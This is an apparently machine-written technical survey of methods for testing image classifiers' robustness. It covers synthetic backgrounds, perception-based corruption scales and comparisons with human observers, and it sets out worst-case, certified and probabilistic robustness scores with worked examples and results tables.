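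*ObjectCompose* (2024) keeps the object from a real photograph and uses an image generator to replace the background, following a caption or a request for particular colours or textures. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tests a diffusion classifier, which chooses the class whose description best helps an image generator reconstruct the picture, on these kinds of backgrounds. The classifier's accuracy was 91.4% with the original backgrounds, 76.8% with altered colours and 72.4% with altered textures.

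The experiment also tested the classifier on objects with no background, where it scored 81.3%. Of the 19-point loss from altered textures, 10 points came from removing the original background and 9 from adding a distracting one. A comparison model, OpenCLIP, scored 97.1% without backgrounds, about the same as on the original pictures. So cutting the objects out had not made them hard to recognise, and the diffusion classifier did depend on their surroundings.

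### When the classifier fails because the image looks artificial

A classifier trained on photographs might miss a rendered mug because the glaze looks like plastic, but recognise a real mug in the same place. Comparisons between scenes would still hold if this lowered every score by the same amount, but how artificial an object looks can depend on the factor under test. For example, a rendered metal hammer may look convincing in soft light and wrong under a bright lamp. Researchers would then attribute an error caused by the rendering to the lighting.

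The simplest check is to render each object in an easy scene. Leclerc and colleagues used a plain white background and described the resulting accuracies as reasonable. That was true for most of the objects with available figures, including the banana (96.8%) and the lemon (100%). But accuracy was only 17.5% for the bowl, compared with 84% on ImageNet photographs of bowls, and 13.4% for the mug, compared with 42% on ImageNet photographs of mugs.

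They then placed the same mug in 408 different surroundings. Recognition was most accurate against skies, fields and mountains and least accurate indoors and in cities, apparently because busy backgrounds with many edges make the mug harder to pick out. Because the mug was the same throughout, the comparison between backgrounds is still informative, but the absolute accuracy is very weak evidence of how accurately classifiers recognize real mugs.

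They also made a more demanding comparison, between renderings and photographs. They modelled a real studio room and a set of real objects in 3D, and chose ten rendered scenes for each object, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated each scene in the actual room, aligning the objects with a phone app that laid the rendering over the camera's view. In 85% of cases the classifier was right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

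The classifier was right on half the renderings and wrong on the other half, so unrelated results would agree 50% of the time. Agreement of 85% is therefore strong evidence that most of these failures were real. It is also close to a best case, because the researchers had scanned the objects and adjusted their surfaces by hand. Even then, agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and drill. Testers who use 3D models downloaded from a website should expect lower agreement overall.

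Kar and colleagues had no labelled photographs of this kind, so they compared their focus effects with 200 images made in the professional program Adobe After Effects. The correlation between a model's errors on the two sets of images was 0.80, clearly higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. This supports using depth, but the After Effects images are also synthetic.

Human review catches a different fault, images that do not match their labels. *PUG* points out that image generators sometimes ignore part of a request, and *ImageNet-D* used human reviewers to confirm that each image was valid and showed a single class. Rendered sets also need this check, even though their labels record exactly which object was placed in the scene. *PUG* selected its 3D models by hand but did not filter the finished images for occlusion, so scenery may hide the labeled object in some of them.

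## Setting the strength of perturbations by human perception

The effect of a corruption algorithm at a fixed setting can vary greatly between photographs. For example, a program might add 100 to every pixel value. In a dark photograph with values from 20 to 80, this raises the values to between 120 and 180 and makes the objects easier to see. In a bright photograph with values from 180 to 240, every sum exceeds the maximum of 255, so the whole image turns white. ImageNet-C's five severities are fixed settings of this kind, so the same severity of brightness can make objects harder to see in some photographs and easier to see in others.

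*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring a perturbation's strength on the image itself, by how much it degrades what a person sees. The paper uses this scale to write requirements for vision software, based on how much change people tolerate. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the scale to define a robustness score, visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR), which averages a classifier's performance over the full range of visible degradation, from none to total.

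### Measuring visible change

For an original image x and a corrupted version x′, the visible change is

v = max(0, 1 − VIF(x, x′))

Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) measures image quality by estimating how much information a viewer could extract from the corrupted image, as a fraction of what the viewer could extract from the original. It splits each image into layers of coarser and finer detail, treats a corruption as a weakening of each layer plus Gaussian noise, and treats the viewer's visual system as a further source of noise.

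VIF is 1 for an unchanged image and 0 for an image that retains no information. It can exceed 1 when a change improves the image, as with the dark photograph, in which case the formula sets v to 0. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a trace of frost on a photograph gives a visible change of 0.005, and two heavier amounts give 0.71 and 0.96.

VIF is unsuitable for measuring rotation or translation because it compares the two images position by position. Like an ℓp distance, it shows a large change even when a photograph only shifts sideways. Shen and colleagues therefore limit VCR to corruptions that alter pixels in place and leave geometric changes to future work.

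Newer quality measures such as LPIPS and DISTS compare features inside a neural network and may cover more kinds of change. Shen and colleagues prefer VIF because the kinds of change that the newer measures cover may depend unpredictably on their training images. Using the newer measures would also be somewhat circular, since one neural network would be used to set the difficulty of a test for another.

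### From random settings to a score

The procedure for one corruption has five steps:

1. Draw a photograph and a parameter value at random, corrupt the photograph, and compute v. Shen and colleagues made 50,000 images for each corruption in this way.
2. Sort the corrupted images into 40 groups by visible change.
3. In each group with enough images, compute the share that the classifier labels correctly.
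4. Fit a smooth curve through these shares that never rises as v increases. At v = 0 the curve starts from the classifier's accuracy on clean images.
5. Take the area under the curve between v = 0 and v = 1.

The area under the curve is the average accuracy over the whole range, with every level of visible change weighted equally. A group with 2,000 images counts no more than a group with 200, so the score does not depend on which strengths the random settings produce most often. The curve is less certain where groups are small. With 20 images and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points.

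A second version of the score replaces accuracy with how often the classifier makes the same prediction on a corrupted image as on the original. This requires no labels, so an operator can compute it on images from a camera in use.

Shen and colleagues suggest weighting the levels unequally when the application calls for it, for example by giving heavy snow more weight for a system used in the Arctic.

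### Two indices for comparing a model with people

If people take the same test, they have a curve too. Call it h(v), and call the model's curve m(v). Shen and colleagues define two indices, with all integrals running from 0 to 1:

HMRI = 1 − ∫ max(0, h(v) − m(v)) dv / ∫ h(v) dv

MRSI = ∫ max(0, m(v) − h(v)) dv / ∫ m(v) dv

The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is the share of the area under the human curve that also lies under the model's curve. It equals 1 only if the model is at least as good as people at every level of visible change. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is the share of the area under the model's curve that lies above the human curve.

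In an invented example, people's accuracy is 1 − v and a model's is 0.9(1 − v). The areas under the two curves are 0.50 and 0.45. The model is never more accurate than people, so its MRSI is 0. The area between the curves is 0.05, so its HMRI is 1 − 0.05/0.50 = 0.9.

A second model is right half the time however badly the image is damaged. Its area is 0.50, the same as people's, but it is less accurate than they are up to v = 0.5 and more accurate after that. The area between the two curves is 0.125 on each side of that point, which gives an HMRI of 0.75 and an MRSI of 0.25. Comparing only the areas under the curves would miss these differences and suggest that the model matched people.

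### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

Shen and colleagues tested 14 corruptions, nine of which have versions in ImageNet-C or among its spare corruptions. The table gives the share of the range of visible change that each test set covers, where a group counts as covered if it holds at least 20 images. (The published shares are all multiples of 1/39, so one of the 40 groups seems to be missing from the count.)

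| Corruption | ImageNet-C (%) | VCR test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

ImageNet-C covers less of the range even though it has five times as many images per corruption. Random settings also leave gaps. The amount of shot noise and impulse noise grows exponentially with the parameter, so only a few random values produce a slight change, and the fitted curve has to interpolate across that gap.

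Almost all of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images have a visible change of at least 0.5, and this affects how models rank. A ResNet-50 trained only on the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet has higher accuracy on these images than a variant also trained on ordinary photographs. The variant scores higher under VCR, which includes mild noise. Shen and colleagues call the ImageNet-C result biased. It is biased for someone who cares about all noise levels equally, but a user whose camera produces only heavy noise might still prefer ImageNet-C's ranking.

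### People and networks on the same scale

The human curves came from 7,718 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the worker chose one of 16 categories. After removing people who failed a qualification test or attention checks, Shen and colleagues had about 50,000 answers on original images and 70,000 on corrupted ones, or roughly 125 for each corruption and level of visible change.

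They compared these curves with those of existing networks, the newest from 2023. (The paper reports 21 networks but lists 19, apparently because it counts the two DeiT transformers twice.) On Gaussian noise, no network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. DINOv2, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, and the DeiT-Base that leads RobustBench's ImageNet-C list came closest. All three were more accurate than people at visible changes above 0.85, which leave little of the picture.

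On uniform noise, DeiT-Base, the larger network, had the higher HMRI, but DeiT-Small had the higher MRSI. DeiT-Base was closer to human performance up to a visible change of about 0.8, after which its accuracy collapsed while DeiT-Small's fell less. Someone choosing between them would need to know how noisy the images will be.

Three networks also reached an HMRI of 1 for consistency on each of these noises, but the human standard for consistency is probably too low. No worker saw the same photograph twice, corrupted or not, so the answers on a corrupted image and on its original must come from different people, and any disagreement between them counts as human inconsistency. A network's answers are compared only with its own, and every network was more consistent than people when the visible change was small.

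Networks fell furthest behind humans on blur. The table gives accuracy scores for glass blur and frost, before and after Shen and colleagues retrained two networks on about 12,000 images made with their method. The human scores are calculated from the published indices, since the human area times HMRI equals the model's area times (1 − MRSI).

| Corruption | Network | People's score | Network's score | HMRI | Score after retraining | HMRI after retraining |
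|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | Standard ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.468 | 0.569 | 0.647 | 0.770 |
| Glass blur | Stylized-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.334 | 0.407 | 0.572 | 0.687 |
| Frost | Standard ResNet-50 | 0.81 | 0.429 | 0.521 | 0.575 | 0.690 |
| Frost | Stylized-ImageNet | 0.81 | 0.423 | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.625 |

Retraining helped in every case, but the test used the same corruptions as the retraining, so the gains are weak evidence that retraining helps with unfamiliar corruptions.

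People's accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly beyond a turning point, and both the turning point and the slope varied between corruptions. Two images with the same visible change can therefore differ in how hard they are to recognise. VIF is still better than parameter values for comparing corruptions, because it puts them on a common scale of lost information.

The human curves were statistically indistinguishable within each of two families of corruptions, one of four noises (shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform) and one of five blurs (excluding motion blur). Shen and colleagues suggest measuring people on one member of a family and reusing the result for the rest, which would save about five and a half hours of answering time per corruption. However, with so few answers at each level, a real difference of a few points could go unnoticed. Networks still need a test on each corruption,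 because they performed better on uniform than on Gaussian noise at high levels.

### Laboratory comparisons in 2018 and 2021

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) used the same task in a laboratory. Their twelve experiments, most with five or six participants, produced 82,880 answers. Three networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) matched people on greyscale images and on images with swapped colours. People outperformed the networks on the other ten distortions, slightly on low contrast and by much more on noise, blur and rotation.

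Networks trained on a distortion beat people on that distortion, but the benefit rarely carried over to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise. Laugros and colleagues later found strong overlap in robustness to different noises, so whether the benefit carries over must depend on the details of the noise and the training.

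A tester can measure the distortion strength at which accuracy falls to 50%, instead of averaging accuracy over strengths. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) did this for noise and other distortions, estimating that strength from the two nearest measurements. The result is easy to show as a pair of pictures, one at the 50% strength for people and one at the 50% strength for the network, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes at other strengths.

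By 2021 the gap in accuracy between people and models had mostly closed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 datasets, using 85,120 human answers. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the datasets. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and blurred images. The amount of training data made the largest difference. Noisy Student, trained with 300 million images, was much more accurate than people on average.

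Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and models is larger than the 2021 study found, but the two results conflict less than that suggests. People outperformed models on blur in both studies, and blurs make up six of Shen and colleagues' 14 corruptions but only one of the 2021 study's 17 datasets. The later study also omits Noisy Student. An HMRI of 1 requires a model to match people at every level of damage, whereas in the 2021 study a model could outperform people by having a better average.

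### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Two classifiers with equal accuracy may fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure this. It starts from the observed agreement, the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Some agreement arises by chance. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and the errors are independent, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Error consistency is then

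κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80% of images correctly. If their errors were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on 68% of images. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. κ is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both make errors on exactly the same images.

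The 2020 study compared people with 16 networks on silhouettes, line drawings and images with conflicting shape and texture. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with each other. Agreement between people and networks was close to chance in two of the three experiments. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate models also made errors more like people's on the five datasets where people were still ahead, but not on the other 12. A model can therefore be more accurate than people on noisy images and still fail on pictures that any person would recognise. This matters to a company that relies on a human supervisor to judge which images are hard.

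Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, examined how far these figures can be trusted. κ cannot reach 1 when the two sides differ in accuracy. In the silhouette experiment people averaged 75% and networks 54%, so they could agree on at most 79% of images. Chance alone would produce 52% agreement, so κ could not have exceeded (0.79 − 0.52)/0.48, or 0.56, even if the networks had failed on every image that people failed on. If one side makes no errors and the other makes some, κ is 0.

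The number of images also matters, because with 400 images the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. When Klein and colleagues recalculated that study's results on thousands of random resamples of its data, people still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, but each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Neither the 2018 study nor the human comparison in *LAION-C* had reported such intervals. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier, at a difficulty where accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%.

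### Choosing the human baseline

Human performance depends heavily on how long people are allowed to look. The studies by Geirhos and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues all showed images for 200 milliseconds and then a noise pattern, to limit the feedback between brain areas that most image classifiers lack. This is a fair comparison with a person's first glance, but people might do better with more time, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. A driver can look at a foggy sign for two seconds, so a company that wants to replace the driver should also measure human performance with two seconds of viewing.

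The location of the test has a less predictable effect. In the 2021 laboratory experiment, people sat in a dark room at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen, after an eyesight test, and answered an average of 946 questions each. Shen and colleagues' workers averaged about 16 each, on their own computers. A poor screen or a distraction lowers a worker's accuracy, while a browser that shows the image for too long raises it. But a handful of practised observers may not represent people in general, and Shen and colleagues chose online workers because they wanted an average. For low contrast, where visibility depends on the screen, the laboratory seems clearly better.

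People also need categories they know. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a person asked for the exact class would fail because they don't know the breed names. All of these studies used 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. This makes chance accuracy 6.25% and means the scores cannot be compared with ordinary ImageNet-C results.

The network's 1,000 probabilities then have to be combined into 16, and the method used can change the network's answer. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities within each category. If a network assigns similar probabilities to all 1,000 classes because an image is badly distorted, this rule selects "dog" because so many of the classes are dog breeds. The 2020 study used the average probability in each category, which removes that advantage. Summing may have contributed to the networks' tendency in 2018 to answer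 "dog" or "bird" on one distortion, but it cannot explain why ResNet-152 classified almost every very noisy image as a bottle.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) shows that the selection of test images can reverse a comparison. An earlier experiment had cropped or shrunk photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The final reduction cut the share of people who recognised it by 0.71 on average, but cut recognition by algorithms by only 0.14, which looked like a basic difference in how people and machines see. When a machine's failures determined the crops instead, recognition dropped more for the network than for people. Images for a human baseline should therefore be chosen by a rule that uses neither side's answers, such as a random draw sorted by VIF. A set like ImageNet-D, which keeps only images that several classifiers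 got wrong, would heavily bias the comparison in people's favour.

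## Choosing between average, worst-case and probability scores

After choosing the perturbations and their strengths, a tester records whether the classifier is right or wrong on each version of each photograph. Different ways of reducing these results to a single score can rank two classifiers in opposite order. Suppose a tester makes 100 versions of each of 100 photographs. Classifier A gets 99 versions of every photograph right and one wrong. Classifier B gets every version of 95 photographs right and every version of the other five wrong.

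| Score | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | how often the classifier is right over all versions | 99% | 95% |
| Worst-case accuracy | share of photographs it gets right in every version | 0% | 95% |
| Probability score, 1% allowed | share of photographs it gets wrong in at most 1% of versions | 100% | 95% |
| Probability score, 0.1% allowed | share of photographs it gets wrong in at most 0.1% of versions | 0% | 95% |

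ImageNet-C's mCE is computed from averages, and pm-k accuracy is a worst-case score over about 20 video frames. The last two rows use probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution. The tester estimates this probability separately for each photograph.

A company that sorts holiday photographs loses about the same amount with every error, so it should prefer A. B is the better choice where a single failure is enough to cause harm, for instance when users can upload slightly altered copies of a banned picture until one gets through. B's errors are also easier to find before release, because they occur on every version of the five difficult photographs.

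### Searching over rotations and translations

Attackers usually search for the worst change to an image's pixels by following the gradient of the loss, as PGD does. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this also works for rotations and shifts. It allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image's width (24 pixels for ImageNet and 3 for CIFAR-10). The search covers only three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift.

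With so few numbers to vary, a tester can try a grid of values. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. The table compares this grid search with searches that need less computation, on networks of the time trained in the ordinary way.

| How the search picks the transformation | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
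|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 75.96 | 92.62 |
| One random draw | 63.39 | 60.93 |
| 200 gradient steps | 63.12 | 62.69 |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 47.83 | 20.13 |
| Worst of the 775 grid points | 31.42 | 2.80 |

Engstrom and colleagues found that following the gradient for 200 steps was no better than a single random draw at finding the worst-case angle and shift. When they plotted the loss against angle and shift, they saw many low peaks, and a gradient search stops at the nearest one. Ordinary gradient-based attack software would have given a worst-case accuracy of 63% on ImageNet, twice what a grid search gives.

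Even the grid search gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Its angles are 2 degrees apart and its ImageNet shifts are 12 pixels apart. The angles that fool a network are scattered over the range, so some failures probably lie between grid points. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the tester also reports how thorough the search was.

Rotating and shifting a photograph pushes part of it out of the frame, so accuracy might fall because the object is lost. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on images padded with black so that nothing was cut off. Grid accuracy on ImageNet was even lower, at 15.38%.

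However, the black filling is itself a weakness, because a tilted camera would record more of the scene in the corners. Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with mirrored image content, and networks trained with one filling lost significant accuracy when tested with the other. Part of the measured failure may therefore come from the edges rather than the rotation.

The choice between average and worst-case scores also affects how large the difference between two training methods appears. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training of the ImageNet network raised its average accuracy on random transformations from 63.39% to 68.60%, but raised its worst-case accuracy over the grid only from 31.42% to 32.90% and lowered its clean accuracy by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image gave 73.19% on random transformations and 52.76% on the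 grid, with no loss on clean images. The second method was therefore less than 5 points better on the average score and about 20 points better on the worst-case score.

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks hardly helped. On the grid, the CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 6.02% and the MNIST network scored 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for an ordinary MNIST network.

### Proving that no rotation fails

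A grid search can find failures but cannot rule them out, because infinitely many angles lie between any two grid points. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives the right label for every transformation in a stated range. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which produces such proofs for rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, and changes of brightness and contrast, alone or combined.

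Existing software can check a network on a whole region of images at once, provided that the region has a simple shape. The set of all rotated copies of a photograph does not, so DeepG encloses it. For each pixel it finds two straight lines, one always below and one always above the pixel's brightness as the angle changes. Balunović and colleagues illustrate the lower line with one pixel of a handwritten digit that turns by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees), where brightness runs from 0 to 1:

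1. DeepG rotates the digit by a few random angles and records the pixel's brightness, which is 0.98 at 0.1 radians and 0.44 at 0.7. The best line that stays below all five samples is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
2. That line may be too high between the samples. It certainly is at zero rotation, where it gives 1.07 although no pixel can be brighter than 1. DeepG therefore calculates how fast the gap between the line and the true brightness can change. If the gap changes by at most 2 per radian, then anywhere in a segment 0.1 radians wide it lies within 0.1 of its value at the middle. DeepG keeps splitting the segment with the largest possible error until its estimate is tight enough, and here it finds an error of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.
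3. DeepG lowers the line by both amounts, to 0.97 − 0.9φ. The pixel's brightness cannot fall below this line at any angle in the range.

The checking software then computes the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class over the enclosed region. If the correct class's lowest score is higher than every other class's highest score, the proof is complete.

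Earlier methods used a fixed minimum and maximum for each pixel. At 0.1 radians, DeepG's lower line is at 0.88, but a fixed minimum must be 0.44 or less because the pixel gets that dark at 0.7 radians. The region within the fixed bounds therefore contains many images that no rotation produces. If the network might fail on one of them, the proof fails, so a failed proof does not show that the network has an error. DeepG's region is smaller but still too large in places, so it will fail to certify some robust images.

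A successful certificate applies to one image, one network and one range of transformations. It also holds only if software makes the transformed image by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of four old ones. The certificate does not cover a new photo taken with the camera tilted, because that photo has different noise and blur.

Computation time has been the main obstacle, because DeepG solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel and was not designed for graphics processors. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a verifier that ran between 60 and 42,600 times faster than existing ones, fast enough to use during training. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) kept DeepG's approach but replaced its repeated steps with formulas that a graphics processor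 can evaluate in parallel, which made it up to 526 times faster. It reports significant certification results without special training on TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of 64-by-64-pixel images. The researchers, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

An alternative called randomized smoothing classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that the answer holds over some range of changes. The size of the majority is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues reject the method for their purpose because they require certainty.

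Engstrom and colleagues also used a majority vote over random transformations, but without such a theorem. The vote and worst-of-ten training together raised grid accuracy on ImageNet to 56%.

### The probability of failure around one image

For an image x with true label y, a classifier f and a distribution D of perturbations, probabilistic robustness is

PR(x) = P[f(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn from D

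For blur or fog, the tester draws the corruption's settings from D instead of adding a δ. If PR is 0.999 for a photograph of a toucan under random motion blur, the classifier gets one in a thousand blurred versions wrong. Averaging PR over all test photographs gives the ordinary average accuracy, so the extra information is in how PR varies between photographs.

To estimate PR, the tester draws n perturbations independently and counts the failures. Often there are none, but that does not mean the failure probability p is zero. The chance of seeing no failure in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

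(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 draws without a failure, the tester can claim that p is below 1%. Claiming that p is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 draws without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would need about 47,000 draws. The tester should fix n in advance, because adding draws until the bound is low enough invalidates it.

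This bound applies to a single photograph. Repeating the test on 10,000 photographs requires 300 million classifications, which take more than eight hours at 10,000 a second. The bound also does not cover attacks, because an attacker will not choose perturbations at random.

### Error bars on an accuracy

When there are some failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range for the true accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets k of n images right. The lower end of the 95% interval is the accuracy at which a result of k or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the accuracy at which a result of k or fewer would have that probability. Statistical software computes both ends from the binomial distribution, without the usual bell-curve approximation, which becomes unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%.

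| Correct answers | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.8% |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% | 89.4% to 90.6% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96.4% to 100% |

The failure rate in the last row could be as high as 3.6%, slightly more than the 3% from the 3/n rule, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end.

All these intervals assume that the n answers are independent, which is often untrue in robustness tests. Suppose a tester makes 100 noisy copies of each of 100 photographs, and the classifier fails on every copy of ten photographs but gets the other 9,000 copies right. The test has only 100 independent photographs, so the correct interval is the one in the first row, not the third row's margin of about half a point. Neighbouring video frames and the five severities of one ImageNet-C image are not independent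 either. Adding copies improves the estimate for each photograph, but a reliable figure for photographs in general requires more photographs.

Comparing two models takes fewer images when both are tested on the same ones, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. On 1,000 images, accuracies of 90% and 91% have widely overlapping confidence intervals. But if the models disagree on only ten images and the more accurate model is right on all ten, the difference is probably real. Ten tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only about once in 500 tries.

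### Failures too rare to sample

Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are as rare as one in a million. Webb and colleagues (2019) estimated probabilistic robustness by multi-level splitting, a method from the early 1950s that breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first formal definition of probabilistic robustness to their paper.

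The method needs a measure of how close the classifier is to failing. A convenient one is the margin, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, which turns positive when the classifier fails. With round numbers, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations of the image and compute the margin for each. All of them may be well below zero.
2. Set a threshold that the highest 100 margins exceed. The probability of exceeding it is about 0.1.
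3. Discard the other 900 perturbations and replace them with copies of the best 100. Move each copy by small random steps, chosen so that the copies still follow the original distribution, and undo any step that takes the margin below the threshold. This gives 1,000 varied perturbations from the most dangerous tenth.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ever higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the proportions from all the rounds.

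Six rounds with a proportion of 0.1 each give a failure probability of one in a million. With 20 steps per copy, this takes about 100,000 classifications, whereas plain sampling would need a million on average to see one failure. The tester needs the classifier's scores but not its parameters.

The method works well if the margin rises gradually towards a failure. If failures occupy a small pocket among perturbations that the classifier handles confidently, every copy may miss it, and the estimate will then be too low. Engstrom and colleagues found failures at scattered angles, which suggests that this could happen with rotations. Repeating the procedure several times shows how much the estimate varies, but every run may miss the same pocket.

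### Adversarial training under random noise

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods by probabilistic robustness. They trained 229 models of ten designs on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to a 50-class subset of ImageNet. For each test image that a model classified correctly without noise, they drew 100 random noise patterns from a norm ball and counted how often the model was still correct.

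The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 8/255 or 0.12 (about 31/255) in each pixel value. The last two columns show clean accuracy multiplied by PR, which is the share of all test images that the model gets right both with and without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | PR at 8/255 (%) | PR at 0.12 (%) | Right overall at 8/255 (%) | Right overall at 0.12 (%) |
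|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| With uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD variant | 87.55 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 87.2 | 82.9 |

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually raises probabilistic robustness as well as resistance to attacks, and in most cases by more than methods designed for random noise. On this network, the six kinds of adversarial training they tried lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 21 points. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for probabilistic robustness.

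The last two columns are less favourable to adversarial training. Under the milder noise, the standard network classifies 92.6% of all test images correctly and the PGD-trained network 83.5%, because the PGD-trained network misclassifies many more images even without noise. Zhang and colleagues exclude those errors because, in their view, a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not usefully robust. That is a reasonable definition, but someone choosing a network has to count those errors. Under the stronger noise, the PGD-trained network is clearly more accurate.

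Even that advantage disappears with a larger network. A standard ViT-Large, a vision transformer pretrained on other images, had a clean accuracy of 98.46% and a PR of 88.07% at the stronger level, so it was right 86.7% of the time overall. The best of the five adversarially trained versions reached 85.6%.

*PRBench* also reports the share of correctly classified images whose PR is at least 99%, which is 89.82% for the standard ResNet-18 and 98.01% for the PGD-trained one. With 100 draws per image, an image meets this threshold if it fails on at most one draw. An image with a true failure probability of 2% has a 40% chance of meeting it, so a pass does not reliably show that a particular image's true PR is at least 99%. The gap between the two networks is too large for this sampling error to explain.

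### Which distribution to draw from

Randomness alone does not make noise in a norm ball a natural perturbation. Such noise lacks the large-scale structure of fog and blur, and even the strongest noise in the table is far smaller than the typical ℓ∞ distance between neighbouring frames in Gu and colleagues' videos. *PRBench*'s results may be informative about mild sensor noise, but they are not evidence that adversarial training helps in fog, where Ford and colleagues found it harmful.

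Every probability score therefore depends on D, and a tester rarely knows how perturbations are distributed in use. Wang and colleagues propose non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR), the lowest PR over a set of admissible distributions. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of images in light fog and 80% in dense fog. If the tester knows only that dense fog accounts for at most a tenth of foggy images, NPPR is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80%, or 97.1%. With no limit on the share of dense fog, NPPR is 80%.

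NPPR is never higher than the PR of any distribution in the set or lower than worst-case accuracy. If the set includes distributions that always produce one particular perturbation, NPPR equals worst-case accuracy. Its usefulness therefore depends on having good reasons to exclude some distributions.

Wang and colleagues search for the lowest value by training a noise generator to make a fixed classifier fail as often as possible. The generator combines several Gaussian distributions at low resolution, smoothly enlarges the result to the size of the image, and limits every change to a set budget. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, as a share of the images that the network classified correctly without noise.

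| How the test chooses the perturbation | Still correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21 |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28 |
| Laplace noise | 95.13 |
| Learned noise (NPPR) | 76.29 |
| PGD attack, 3 steps | 3.10 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00 |

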